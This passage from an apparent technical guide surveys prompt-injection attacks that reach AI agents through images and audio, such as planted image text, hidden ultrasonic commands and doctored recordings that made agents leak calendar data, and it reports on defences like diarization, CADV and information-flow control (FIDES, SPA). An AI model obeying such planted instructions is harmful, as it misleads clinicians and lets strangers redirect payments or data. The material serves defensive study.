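A scanner caught 49 of 50 such attacks and raised no false alarms on 30 legitimate pull requests, according to Hyrax. This is promising, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would have about a 4% chance of passing all 30 legitimate requests. A large project would need a much bigger test before letting the scanner block changes.

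### Captions that quote and captions that obey

A captioning model can report the request written on the sticker, so the source is still clear to the agent, or it can follow the request. If it follows the request, the caption might be "The kettle is unsafe and beyond repair", with no mention of the sticker.

An agent has little chance of detecting the problem, because the caption contains no instruction for a filter to find and plausibly describes a returned kettle. The attacker's words have become another model's output, so even an agent that ignores every command in a caption would be working from a false account of the photo.

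The caption may also gain priority under the instruction hierarchy, which ranks a model's own earlier messages above tool results. If a separate program writes the caption, a careful developer can return it as a tool result. But if the agent's own model describes the photo in one turn and decides on the refund in the next, the description is one of the model's own messages and gets the higher rank.

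In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether an added instruction could change how a model describes a medical image. They gave four models images, including scans, skin photos, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides, from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a short template, which is essentially a captioning task. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

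| Model | Lesions missed without an attack | Lesions missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These averages combine instructions written on the image, typed into the prompt and placed on a preceding image, so they don't isolate the effect of text in pictures. The models are obsolete, and all of them missed too many cancers even without an attack. But the increases are large, and some of the instructions were so faint or small that a doctor could easily overlook them. Faint text was about as harmful as clear text for GPT-4o and Reka Core. It was much less effective on Claude 3 Opus, which missed 14% of lesions with faint text and 69% with clear text.

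The team then tested whether a second copy of the model could catch the error. They gave it the image and the first copy's answer, and told it to look for malicious content and either repeat that answer or give a better one. Neither this check nor a prompt calling for ethical behavior helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical prompt reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

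A second copy of a model is a weak check because it reads the same planted text and is likely to make the same mistake. A planner that receives only the caption has even less information because it can't see the image. For the kettle, a better check would use information that the sticker can't change, such as the customer's order or a person's inspection of the returned item.

False text can also corrupt the details that would support a conclusion. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which Clusmann co-wrote, tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video. A misleading overlay kept on screen throughout cut accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for o4-mini-high and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Overlays that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy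 less.

In one part of the surgical study, the overlay contained a false claim that a patient was not bleeding. The models had to assess the color, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. Without the overlay, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on every point. With the overlay, its accuracy fell to between 73% and 90% on the four points and to 77% on the verdict. A planner that received such a report might see wrong observations supporting a wrong conclusion and have no reason to doubt either.

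Asking for these intermediate steps was not a reliable defence. With the overlay present, asking for them lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy on the verdict from 50% to 37% but raised Qwen's from 42% to 67%.

Neither medical study passes the faulty description to a separate agent that takes action. Bagdasaryan's team came a little closer in 2023, when a model repeated an instruction from an image in its first reply and followed it in later replies. But there is little evidence on how a text-only planner responds to a caption written by a model that obeyed planted text. In the closest available test, a planner receives a transcript of the text in an image. That test comes from research on a different problem, in which agents should sometimes obey a sign.

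### Signs that an agent should follow

If a developer told captioning models to leave out anything that looks like an instruction, a household robot would get no warning of wet paint on a table, and a driving system would get no warning of a closed road. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign telling drivers to turn right. At a roadblock, the sign prevents a crash, but the same words might only mark the way to a car park, or somebody might have put them up to send the car off a cliff.

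The team tested this problem in two settings. In the first, an agent edits photos by writing short programs with steps such as selecting, replacing and cropping. The user might ask it to make someone's hair pink. Misleading text in the photo was an instruction to make an unsafe edit, make a different edit or answer an unrelated question. Helpful text was a copyright notice that prohibited changes without permission, or a request not to edit the image.

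In the second setting, an agent plans a robot's actions in a room. The user might ask it to put a credit card on a shelf. Misleading text told the agent to throw the card away, drop what it was holding or describe its surroundings instead. Helpful text warned that a microwave was out of use or that the paint on a table was still wet.

The main evaluation used 250 photo-editing cases and 100 robot cases with seven models. In the basic tests, the instruction appeared in white letters in the bottom-right corner. The team counted an instruction as followed if the agent's plan was closer to the instruction's goal than to the user's. This measure is fairly loose, because a plan can move towards a goal without achieving it.

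Most models could copy out the text in more than 80% of images but often ignored it when making a plan. The table gives the percentage of misleading and helpful instructions that each agent followed. The first figure is for the agent alone. The second is for the agent when another model call transcribed the text in the image before the agent made its plan. The third adds a call to judge whether the text was helpful.

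| Model | Misleading text | Helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 → 2.4 → 0.7 | 65.0 → 70.7 → 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 → 3.5 → 0.0 | 3.7 → 21.3 → 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 → 36.0 → 0.7 | 45.3 → 52.0 → 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 → 29.1 → 3.3 | 9.3 → 28.3 → 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 → 5.8 → 0.7 | 2.0 → 1.7 → 90.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0 → 6.0 → 2.3 | 5.0 → 0.1 → 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0 → 4.0 → 0.0 | 3.0 → 1.7 → 38.0 |

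On its own, GPT-5 followed no misleading instructions, but it ignored nearly all the helpful ones. It would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only attacks. GPT-4o had the best balance between following helpful instructions and ignoring misleading ones, though its score depended on the wording. In the photo-editing setting, plain misleading text worked 7.78% of the time, and the most effective wording worked 28.67% of the time.

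Transcribing the text first made misleading instructions more effective on six of the seven models, and their success rate on Gemini rose more than sixfold. The paper's discussion says transcription alone moderately reduces misleading behavior, but in these figures it did so only for GPT-4o. The four larger models also followed more of the helpful instructions. This fits the modality gap, and the team notes that the words of one kind of attack act as a second injection once transcribed.

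This is the closest test of a captioner-to-planner pipeline, but it differs from the accounts agent's case in two important ways. The planner was a vision-language model, not a text-only model working from a caption. Also, the first model's job was to find and copy embedded instructions, so the test covers captions that quote planted text but provides little evidence about captions from a model that obeyed it.

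### Judging a sign by what it asks

The defence behind the third set of figures uses three model calls. An observation agent lists all the text and symbols in the scene that might matter. A judgment agent compares them with the user's request and decides whether they are a legitimate constraint or an attempt to take over the task. An execution agent then makes the plan. It must ignore the text if it is misleading. If the text is helpful, the software hides the user's request and the execution agent works from that text alone.

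With the three-call defence, six of the seven models followed at least 90% of the helpful instructions, while the seventh, DeepSeek, followed 38%. None followed more than 3.3% of the misleading ones. On GPT-4o, a filter that removed every embedded instruction stopped all the misleading text but also all the helpful text. The three-call defence is clearly better than this filter, but its extra calls add delay, which matters in a moving car.

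Chang and colleagues also tried the defence on a real robot arm. Without it, a GPT-4o agent ignored a handwritten wet-paint warning on a toy and packed the toy in a box. In another trial, words on a nearby artwork made the agent refuse a legitimate request. With the defence, the agent heeded the warning and ignored the words on the artwork. The defence was much weaker against computed pixel changes, which still misled a Qwen agent in 34–56% of cases, and JPEG compression worked better against them.

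The judgment agent still has no information about who put up a sign. It decides whether the words fit the scene, and a forged road-closed sign would fit as well as a real one. The paper acknowledges that official-sounding wording may get past such defences. The rule for helpful signs makes a mistake more serious, because an attacker who fools the judgment agent replaces the user's request completely.

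The helpful instructions in these tests, however, all told the agent to avoid something, wait or ask for permission. A forged warning of that kind can still do harm, such as by stopping a robot from working, but the user can usually notice the delay and overrule it. Text that grants permission is more dangerous. In another of the team's examples, a drone had to find a safe roof to land on, and the agent chose a crowded one because of a sign declaring it safe.

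A pipeline could use this difference without knowing who wrote the text. Words in an image could make the agent more cautious, but they could never authorize a critical action, meaning a tool call with outside effects, such as a payment. The sticker on the kettle's box could then lead the agent to hold the return for the bookkeeper to inspect, but not to refund the customer.

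## Audio: transcription and the loss of the speaker

An accounts agent loses nothing by ignoring instructions on stickers, because nobody at the firm gives it instructions that way. But the bookkeeper may speak to the agent instead of typing, so "pay whatever is due" can come through the same microphone as a colleague's phone call, a radio advertisement or a voicemail playing on the desk. The pipeline can't mark every transcript untrusted, because the agent would then ignore the bookkeeper, but if it trusted them all, the agent would take payment instructions from anyone whose voice the microphone picks up.

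OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives audio no authority by default. This default works well for a recording attached to a typed request, but a voice agent that applied the same rule to its own microphone could not act on anything its user said. The agent has to act on some speech and ignore the rest, so it needs evidence of who is speaking, whether they are really present and whether they are talking to the agent. A plain transcript contains almost none of this evidence.

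### Cascaded agents and models that take sound directly

In a cascaded voice agent, the language model receives only a transcript. Developers usually put it in the user message, assuming that the user is speaking. Every voice the microphone picks up then gets the user's rank in the instruction hierarchy.

Other models take sound directly. An encoder converts the audio into tokens or lists of numbers, and the language model processes these alongside any text. Some also produce speech, while others pass their written reply to a separate speech synthesizer, a design that Bogavelli and colleagues call hybrid. The difference matters little here because both kinds receive the user's voice in the same way.

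Cascades are still in use. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports that a cascade was the only workable design for a firm that wanted to run a fast, tool-using voice agent entirely on its own servers. Cascades also produce a transcript before the agent acts. The survey *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that such intermediate outputs make errors easier to locate, but that turning speech into text loses tone of voice and overlapping speech.

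| Question | Cascaded agent with a plain transcript | Model that takes sound directly |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke? | Unknown, unless the words include a name | The voice is in the input, but the model may not use it |
| Where did the voice come from? | Unknown | Echo and loudness give hints, but a single channel has no direction |
| Was it live or recorded? | Unknown | There may be traces of a loudspeaker, but no dependable answer |
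| Was the speaker addressing the agent? | Only the wording can help | Wording, tone and timing can all help |

In both designs, some of the best evidence of whether sound is live or recorded is outside the audio. The software opens either a microphone or a file, and could easily pass on which one it opened. But this doesn't show whether the microphone is picking up a person or a loudspeaker.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a way to express what transcription discards. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ the transcript and $Y$ the answer that a task calls for. The acoustic surplus is

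$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the task is to identify the topic of a news story, the surplus is close to zero, because the words are enough. If the task is to identify the speaker, nearly all the information is in the surplus.

A model that takes sound directly receives the information that a transcript leaves out, but may not use it. Billa compared three such models with cascades, which transcribe the speech first, built on the same underlying language models. One of the three, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The three models also recognized the emotion in a voice less often than a strong cascade did (30–44% compared with 52%), even though the cascade had only a transcript. These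 are small, older models, and Billa didn't test speaker identity, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a model will detect a change of voice just because it receives the audio.

Krčo and colleagues also measured how much speaker information their sabotaged Whisper models held. A simple classifier could pick out the target's voice from the encoder's output about 98% of the time, even for a version trained without the speaker-recognition stage. That version had still learned to react to the target's voice, so the classifier might be less accurate on an ordinary Whisper model.

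### What a perfect transcript leaves out

Better speech recognition doesn't solve the problem. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on generated spoken conversations among three people, with questions such as who disagreed with whom. Each conversation mentions everyone's name at least once, so a careful listener could work out which voice is whose.

Given a perfect transcript with no speaker labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right person 27% of the time, a little worse than guessing at random among three people. With an anonymous label for each speaker, it was right 94% of the time, because the labels let it connect a name in one sentence to everything that person said elsewhere.

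The gap is this large partly because the team building the benchmark kept only questions that a text model got wrong without speaker information and right with it. The result therefore shows how badly a transcript can fail when a conversation depends on knowing the speaker, but not how often real conversations do.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro received the audio itself, it named the right speaker 78% of the time. Agents built for live conversation did much worse, and only one of the ten tested beat guessing. GPT-Realtime got 17% and Gemini 3.1 Live got 6%. The recordings were easier than those from a real office because they had clearly different synthetic voices, no background noise and no overlapping speech.

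Another test used a game in which the agent had to work out from the rules whether it was its turn to speak. The text model was right 49% of the time without speaker labels and 98% with them. Every voice agent scored between 46% and 53%, about the same as guessing. An office agent with this weakness could easily mistake a remark between two colleagues for a request.

### Commands spoken over the user

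*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) studies what happens when an attacker's command overlaps with the user's speech. It treats the user's voice as the only trusted source of sound. The attacker is nearby, can't see inside the model and can't control what the user says. The command doesn't need perfect timing, but it must be audible while the user is talking to the agent.

The team built a benchmark of 2,160 attack recordings covering eight scenarios, from smart-home control to managing money. They used ten methods to make the second command hard for a person to notice or understand. Some methods put the command on ultrasound, which people can't hear but imperfections in a microphone can turn back into speech. Others distorted the command to sound like noise, or used a dialect or foreign language the user might not understand.

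They tested eleven models in a sandbox with simulated tools, and a second language model helped judge whether the agent had followed the attacker. Averaged over the ten methods, the attack success rate was 49.37% across all models, ranging from 26.95% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69.10% on Gemini 3 Pro. The rate varied even more by method. On Gemini 3 Pro, whispered commands worked 16% of the time and ultrasonic ones 92%.

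Flash-Lite's low score is weak evidence that it resists attacks, because it may have failed to understand many of the hidden commands. It completed only 42% of users' requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under attack, Gemini 3 Pro still completed 41% of users' requests, and the attacks succeeded 69.10% of the time. These rates add up to about 110%, so it must have carried out both commands in at least a tenth of cases. In those cases, the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because their own request was completed.

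The team also tested 20 volunteers with a Doubao AI phone, a commercial product with a built-in agent. Ultrasonic commands worked about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In one demonstration, a user asked for the weather and a travel route while a hidden command made the phone share its live location by text message. In tests half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% when the attacker's speaker faced the microphone to 28% when it was at a right angle.

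All eleven models took sound directly, so these rates don't measure how transcription affects an attack. A cascade wouldn't necessarily be safer. Researchers showed years ago that ultrasonic commands could fool voice assistants built on speech recognition. If two voices overlapped, a recognizer might transcribe the user's words, the attacker's or a mixture. If it transcribed both, the language model would receive them as one user message.

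### Instructions inside recordings

An attacker can hide instructions in a recording that the user later gives to the model, without being in the room. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a user who asks a model for help with a meeting recording, video or piece of music. The attacker can alter the recording but can't see or change the user's request. The attacker must also know the model's architecture and weights, which is a much stronger assumption than in the tests with overlapping speech, though many audio models are open.

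The alterations sound like ordinary room echo. They lead the model to write the attacker's instruction in its own reply and then act on it as if it came from the user. Bagdasaryan's team demonstrated a crude version of this attack in 2023. The newer attack is much harder to hear, and it works with requests the attacker never saw.

Averaged across thirteen models, the attacks succeeded between 79% and 96% of the time, depending on the type of misbehavior. The main exception was SpeechGPT, an older model on which most attempts failed. Three of the models could call tools, and the attacks made them run web searches, download files, and read a calendar and email its contents to the attacker. On Voxtral-Mini, the calendar attack worked only 59% of the time, largely because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

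The team then tried the recordings on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Unauthorized tool calls succeeded 58%, 65% and 41% of the time. These figures cover only recordings that had already worked on a related open model, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower.

The attack works less often on longer recordings. When the team altered 15 seconds of audio, success fell from 97% for a one-minute recording to 58% for a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised it to 89%. This is the closest test to a long voicemail or a recorded meeting, but the target was the smallest of the models, and the attack only made it respond that it couldn't hear the audio.

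Defensive prompts gave little protection. Adding examples of attacks to the model's instructions lowered most attack success rates by less than seven percentage points, and asking the model to check its own reply caught only 28% of attacks. A detector that used the model's attention caught 93%, but this fell to 69% when the attacker adapted to it.

These models also processed audio directly, without a transcript. In a cascade, the altered recording would have to fool the speech recognizer, which is a different model from the one the attacker targeted. A cascade might therefore stop this attack but still let through a plainly spoken instruction, which requires no technical skill.

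Stored transcripts create another opportunity. Suppose the firm records its meetings, software turns the recordings into notes, and next month the bookkeeper tells the agent to "do the action items from Tuesday". That instruction gives the notes some authority, much as "pay whatever is due" gives authority to an invoice. If the notes don't label who said what, a visitor's sentence looks the same as one from the firm's owner.

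An attacker can also fake a transcript without making a recording. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which one entry was an email with text presented as an automatically attached transcript of a voice memo. The entry belonged to a broad class of attacks that hide an instruction in legitimate-looking material. That class succeeded in 3.4% of 103,305 attempts, but the fake memo's own success rate can't be inferred from that figure. A line saying that text came from the user's voice can't serve as a trust label, because anybody can type it.

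All these results come from demonstrations. There is no audio counterpart here to the court filings and CVs that people have actually submitted with hidden text. The demonstrations also tested quite different things, and only some of them involved transcription:

| Test | What the language model received |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, eleven models | Sound |
| Liu and colleagues, Doubao phone | Unclear, because the phone is a closed product |
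| Chen and colleagues, thirteen open models and three commercial agents | Sound |
| Krčo and colleagues, bank transfers | A transcript from a sabotaged speech model |
| Shih and colleagues, text model | A perfect transcript, with or without speaker labels |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, fake voice memo | An email claiming to contain a transcript |

None of them tested the exact case of the supplier's voicemail, in which a speech recognizer accurately transcribes a stranger's spoken instruction and a text-only agent reads the transcript. Any effect of the modality gap in that case is still inferred from other experiments.

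### Diarization, verification and source separation

Software can recover some of the missing information about speakers if it runs before the pipeline discards the recording.

To work out who spoke when, a typical diarization program cuts the recording into short pieces and turns each into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice and, ideally, not the words. It then groups similar embeddings and gives each group a label. A common measure of similarity between embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

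$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert \, \lVert e_2 \rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means that the voices are very similar.

*Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) defines speaker verification as deciding whether two recordings come from the same speaker. To check that a command comes from the bookkeeper, the firm first stores a sample of the bookkeeper's voice, a step called enrollment. The software then compares each new command with the sample and accepts the command if the score $s$ is above a threshold.

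Source separation splits a recording of overlapping voices into a track for each voice. This helps because an embedding of audio with two people talking at once describes neither of them well.

General-purpose audio models are not yet a good substitute for dedicated speaker verification software. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* that such models had limited ability without extra training and still performed worse than conventional systems after it. In *TS-SP*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model for the task and reduced its equal error rate to 4.37%, from 7.01% with another training method. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts strangers at the same rate as it rejects the right person. At 4.37%, the system would reject about two of a bookkeeper's 50 spoken commands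 a day and accept roughly one stranger in 23. A stricter threshold would stop more strangers but also reject more of the bookkeeper's commands.

Telephone audio may make speakers harder to verify, so voicemail is a poor place to rely on a voice match. When Krčo's team limited recordings to the frequencies a telephone carries, activation of their voice-triggered backdoor fell by about two-fifths, though the result varied greatly between training runs. They suggest that some cues that distinguish speakers lie outside that range.

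A recording or a good clone of the bookkeeper's voice can also match the stored sample. Checks for live speech exist, but *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of audio-agent security, treats them as one of several separate defences. It finds that existing systems use different mechanisms to decide whether speech was meant for the device, whether an instruction may guide the agent and whether a voice is genuine. A pipeline that runs only one of these checks can easily treat its result as an answer to the other two questions.

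### Separating voices and comparing them

Liu and colleagues combined separation with voice comparison in a defence called CADV (Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification), which doesn't need a stored sample of anyone's voice. The software splits the incoming sound into a main and a secondary track, and checks whether the secondary track is loud enough to matter. It then compares the speaker embeddings of the two tracks. Finally, it transcribes the secondary track to see whether it contains meaningful words or just laughter and noise. The software blocks the input only if there is a second track, in a different voice, with meaningful speech.

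The defence detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the method. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, averaged over the eleven models.

| How the attacker disguised the command | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 81.55 | 33.95 |
| Short pulses | 75.50 | 25.09 |
| Foreign language | 72.36 | 29.00 |
| High frequency | 70.55 | 2.32 |
| Dialect | 56.18 | 18.82 |
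| Noise-like texture | 48.95 | 6.18 |
| Altered speed | 42.32 | 20.36 |
| Scrambled frequencies | 32.95 | 2.32 |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.59 | 0.68 |
| Whisper | 5.77 | 0.55 |

CADV cut the average over all ten methods from 49.37% to 13.93%, and it beat two defences that only added warnings or reminders to the prompt. But a third of ultrasonic commands still worked, which is far too many for an agent that can make payments.

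CADV also raises false alarms when several people are talking. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of harmless commands in a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. The team suggests that the agent could ask the user to confirm in such cases. A bookkeeper in a busy office might then have to confirm about a third of commands, and would probably soon say yes without listening.

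The defence would also fit the supplier's voicemail poorly. CADV treats the main voice as the user's, but the main voice on the voicemail belongs to the supplier's clerk. It might still usefully flag the fainter voice as different from the clerk's. If the attacker had instead phoned the firm and left a message alone, CADV would have no second voice to compare. The team acknowledges that it would also have trouble with a recording or close imitation of the main speaker's voice.

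### The voicemail with and without speaker labels

Without speaker labels, the transcript most naturally reads as if the clerk both asked about the payment and told the agent to skip approval. If the software returns the transcript as a tool result, the model has some reason to be careful, but it still can't report that a second person spoke.

With diarization and verification, the software could attach a record like this to the transcript:

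| Time | Voice | Comparison with stored samples | What the voice said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:21 | SPEAKER_00 | Matches the supplier's clerk from earlier calls | Asked about a late payment |
| 0:21–0:25 | SPEAKER_01 | No match | Told the agent to skip approval |

The agent can now tell the bookkeeper that an unknown second voice spoke for four seconds and tried to give it an instruction. Diarization labels alone would support most of that report. The clerk's question remains usable, so the agent can look up the invoice without discarding the whole message.

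The record is only as accurate as the programs that made it. If diarization missed the change of voice, it would label both sentences SPEAKER_00, and a match with the clerk's sample would then wrongly credit the clerk with the instruction. The software should therefore keep the audio and the match scores so that someone can check a disputed label.

Now suppose that the software identifies the second voice correctly. The name helps, but the agent still lacks what it needs to skip approval:

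| If the second voice belongs to | What the name tells the agent | Why the agent still can't skip approval |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's manager | The supplier wants its money sooner | A supplier has no say over the firm's approval rules |
| The firm's owner | Someone with power over payments said these words | The owner may have said them last year, about another bill, to another person |
| The bookkeeper | The agent's own user said these words | The rule may exist precisely so that the bookkeeper can't approve payments alone |

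The owner's case is the easiest to get wrong. The voice could match perfectly and the recording could be genuine, but the sentence might still come from an old conversation that somebody played into the supplier's phone. Even if the owner had spoken live, a voicemail from a supplier would be a strange way to change the firm's rules. The match is evidence about where the words came from, but the firm has to decide what they can authorize.

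A study of voice commands in cars tested this decision separately from speech and speaker recognition. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, gave language models an accurate transcript together with the speaker's role, whether the car had authenticated them, and whether the command might be a replayed recording. They wrote each case as

$$x = (c, s, v, \mathcal{T}),$$

where $c$ is the command, $s$ the information about the speaker and source, $v$ the state of the vehicle and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of available tools. The model had to choose among seven decisions, including to act, refuse, ask for confirmation or leave the action to the driver.

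The speaker's identity is only part of $s$, and the right decision can change even when the speaker is the same. When the driver of a parked car asks for a different temperature, the car should comply. When the driver asks to turn off lane assist at highway speed, the reference answer is to leave that to the driver's own controls. A passenger who asks to unlock the doors of a parked car should have to confirm the request.

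On 202 such cases, GPT-4o and two Gemini models chose the reference decision between 83.2% and 89.1% of the time. In the 161 cases where the car should not have acted immediately, each of them approved the action two or three times. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so 22 times. The models had correct information about the speaker, so perfect diarization and verification wouldn't have prevented these errors. Afroze and colleagues conclude that separate software should check permissions and the state of the car before any command takes effect.

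For the accounts agent, that means keeping the approval step in the payment system, where a transcript cannot disable it. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation of speech becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. At that boundary, the agent can accept the clerk's question as a reason to look up an invoice, but it can accept the instruction to skip approval only as a note that somebody said it, with the time, the voice label and the recording attached.

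## Rules for carrying trust labels through a conversion

A payment system can reject the voicemail's instruction to skip approval only if it still has a record that the instruction came from a stranger. By the time the agent proposes a payment, the words may have passed through a transcript, a summary and the agent's own plan. Information-flow control keeps such records by attaching a label to every value, computing a new label whenever a program combines values, and checking the labels before a critical action. Dorothy Denning described the mathematics in 1976. Some labels protect secrets by recording who may read a value, but the accounts agent mainly needs integrity labels, which record how far to trust a value.

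### The least trusted input sets the label

The simplest scheme, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, has two integrity labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), in the order $T \sqsubseteq U$. The join of two labels, written $\sqcup$, is the lowest label at or above both, so $T \sqcup T = T$ and $T \sqcup U = U$. If a program $f$ turns inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into an output $y$, the label propagation rule is

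$$\ell(y) = \ell(f) \sqcup \ell(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n).$$

A single untrusted input makes the output untrusted. The term $\ell(f)$ covers the program and whatever caused the agent to run it.

| Conversion | What goes in | Label of the text |
|---|---|---|
| OCR of the posted invoice | An outsider's page (U), the firm's OCR engine (T) | U |
| Transcription of the bookkeeper's dictation | A recording the firm accepts as genuine (T), a speech recognizer (T) | T |
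| The same dictation with a visitor talking in the background | A recording of two people (U), a speech recognizer (T) | U |
| The same dictation through a sabotaged recognizer | A genuine recording (T), a recognizer the firm can't vouch for (U) | U |
| A caption of the kettle photo | A customer's photo (U), the bookkeeper's request (T), a captioning model (T) | U |
| A summary of the firm's payment policy and a supplier's email | The policy (T), the email (U), a language model (T) | U |

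Neither accuracy nor rewording changes the label. A caption that rewrites the sticker's claim still depends on the sticker.

A more detailed label can list everyone who could have written a value. The join is then the union of the lists. Notes from a meeting between the firm's owner and a visitor would get the label {owner, visitor}. If only the owner may authorize payments, the notes would not count as an authorization, even if the owner did most of the talking.

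This rule is easy to apply to a converter because the pipeline can list the converter's inputs. A five-line converter would need one more variable to copy the attachment's label to the text.

Software can carry labels through a conversion without the developer's help. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a command shell for agents that tracks which files and network addresses each command opens. The shell combines their labels with the label of the agent's context and attaches the result to everything the command writes. Their motivating example includes the PDF extractor pdftotext. If the PDF is untrusted, the shell labels the extracted text file untrusted too, and the label stays on that file in later sessions.

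The shell gives each file one label, however, and doesn't track which input affected which output. If one command converted twenty attachments, all twenty text files would get the worst label of any attachment. The developer could avoid this by running a separate command for each attachment.

### How FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the planner

Labeling the text is the easy part. If the agent's language model then reads it, the rule makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, including its decision to pay a bill. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next step. For the invoice, it would work like this:

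1. The OCR tool returns structured data, and a wrapper around the tool labels each field. The time at which the firm's scanner read the page might be trusted, while the text of the page is untrusted.
2. FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the conversation so far. It shows the planner any field that wouldn't lower the conversation's trust. It stores every other field in memory and shows the planner only a variable name.
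3. The planner chooses a tool and can pass the variable to it by name, without seeing the contents. Because no untrusted text has entered the conversation, the planner's choice is still trusted.
4. If the task requires somebody to read the text, the planner can send the variable to a second language model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the conversation's label and those of all the variables the second model read.
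5. Just before a tool runs, FIDES replaces the variable names with their contents. Each argument keeps its own label, and ordinary code checks the call and its arguments against a policy. If the check fails, the tool doesn't run.

A policy can set different limits for different arguments. For instance, FIDES could require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body. Untrusted text can still fool the second model. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes it write an empty summary. The summary remains untrusted, so the agent can't use it to choose the recipient.

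If the planner can't continue without knowing what a document contains, it can open a variable, but this makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES can instead require the second model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list. The label records the type of answer as well as its trust, and a policy may let a single untrusted yes or no affect a critical action. An attacker who controls that answer can't put a new account number into the planner's context, but can still cause trouble if the question is "Is this invoice due?"

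### What FIDES blocks in practice

Costa and colleagues tested both FIDES and an ordinary planner on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 planted instructions succeeded against the ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. (These counts leave out cases that the team judged the benchmark had scored wrongly.)

The team marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the zero shows only that the checks work when the labels are right. A real firm has to label its data before it knows which fields attacks will use.

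The cost shows up in the tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them, in percent:

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables recovered much of the performance lost to the checks in three settings. But in travel, where the policy already allowed most of the tools, the variables mainly led GPT-4o to make mistakes. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better.

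Banking is different because in about 44% of its tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the data contains, for example when the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The policies and version of FIDES that the team tested were meant to let even a perfect model complete only the other 56%. "Pay whatever is due" resembles these tasks, so a better model won't remove the problem.

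### SPA, CaMeL and planning before reading

FIDES plans one step at a time. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the planner write the whole plan before any tool runs. Its opening example is an invoice that a user asks an agent to save on Monday and pay on Tuesday. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and an instruction to the agent. Either could do harm on Tuesday, and the account number could do so even if the agent followed the user's intended plan exactly.

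In SPA, the planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools and stored data, but never the data itself. It writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step, so that a checker can work out in advance which values each step depends on. For a step $s$ that uses values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the checker computes

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}(s) = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n),$$

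where $pc$ is the label of the conditions under which the step runs. (SPA orders integrity labels the other way up, but the rule still keeps the lowest trust.) If the plan is "pay if the email says it's urgent", the payment is untrusted even when the amount and the account come from the firm's records, because the email decides whether the payment happens. If any tool call falls short of the integrity that the tool requires, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't ask the planner for another one.

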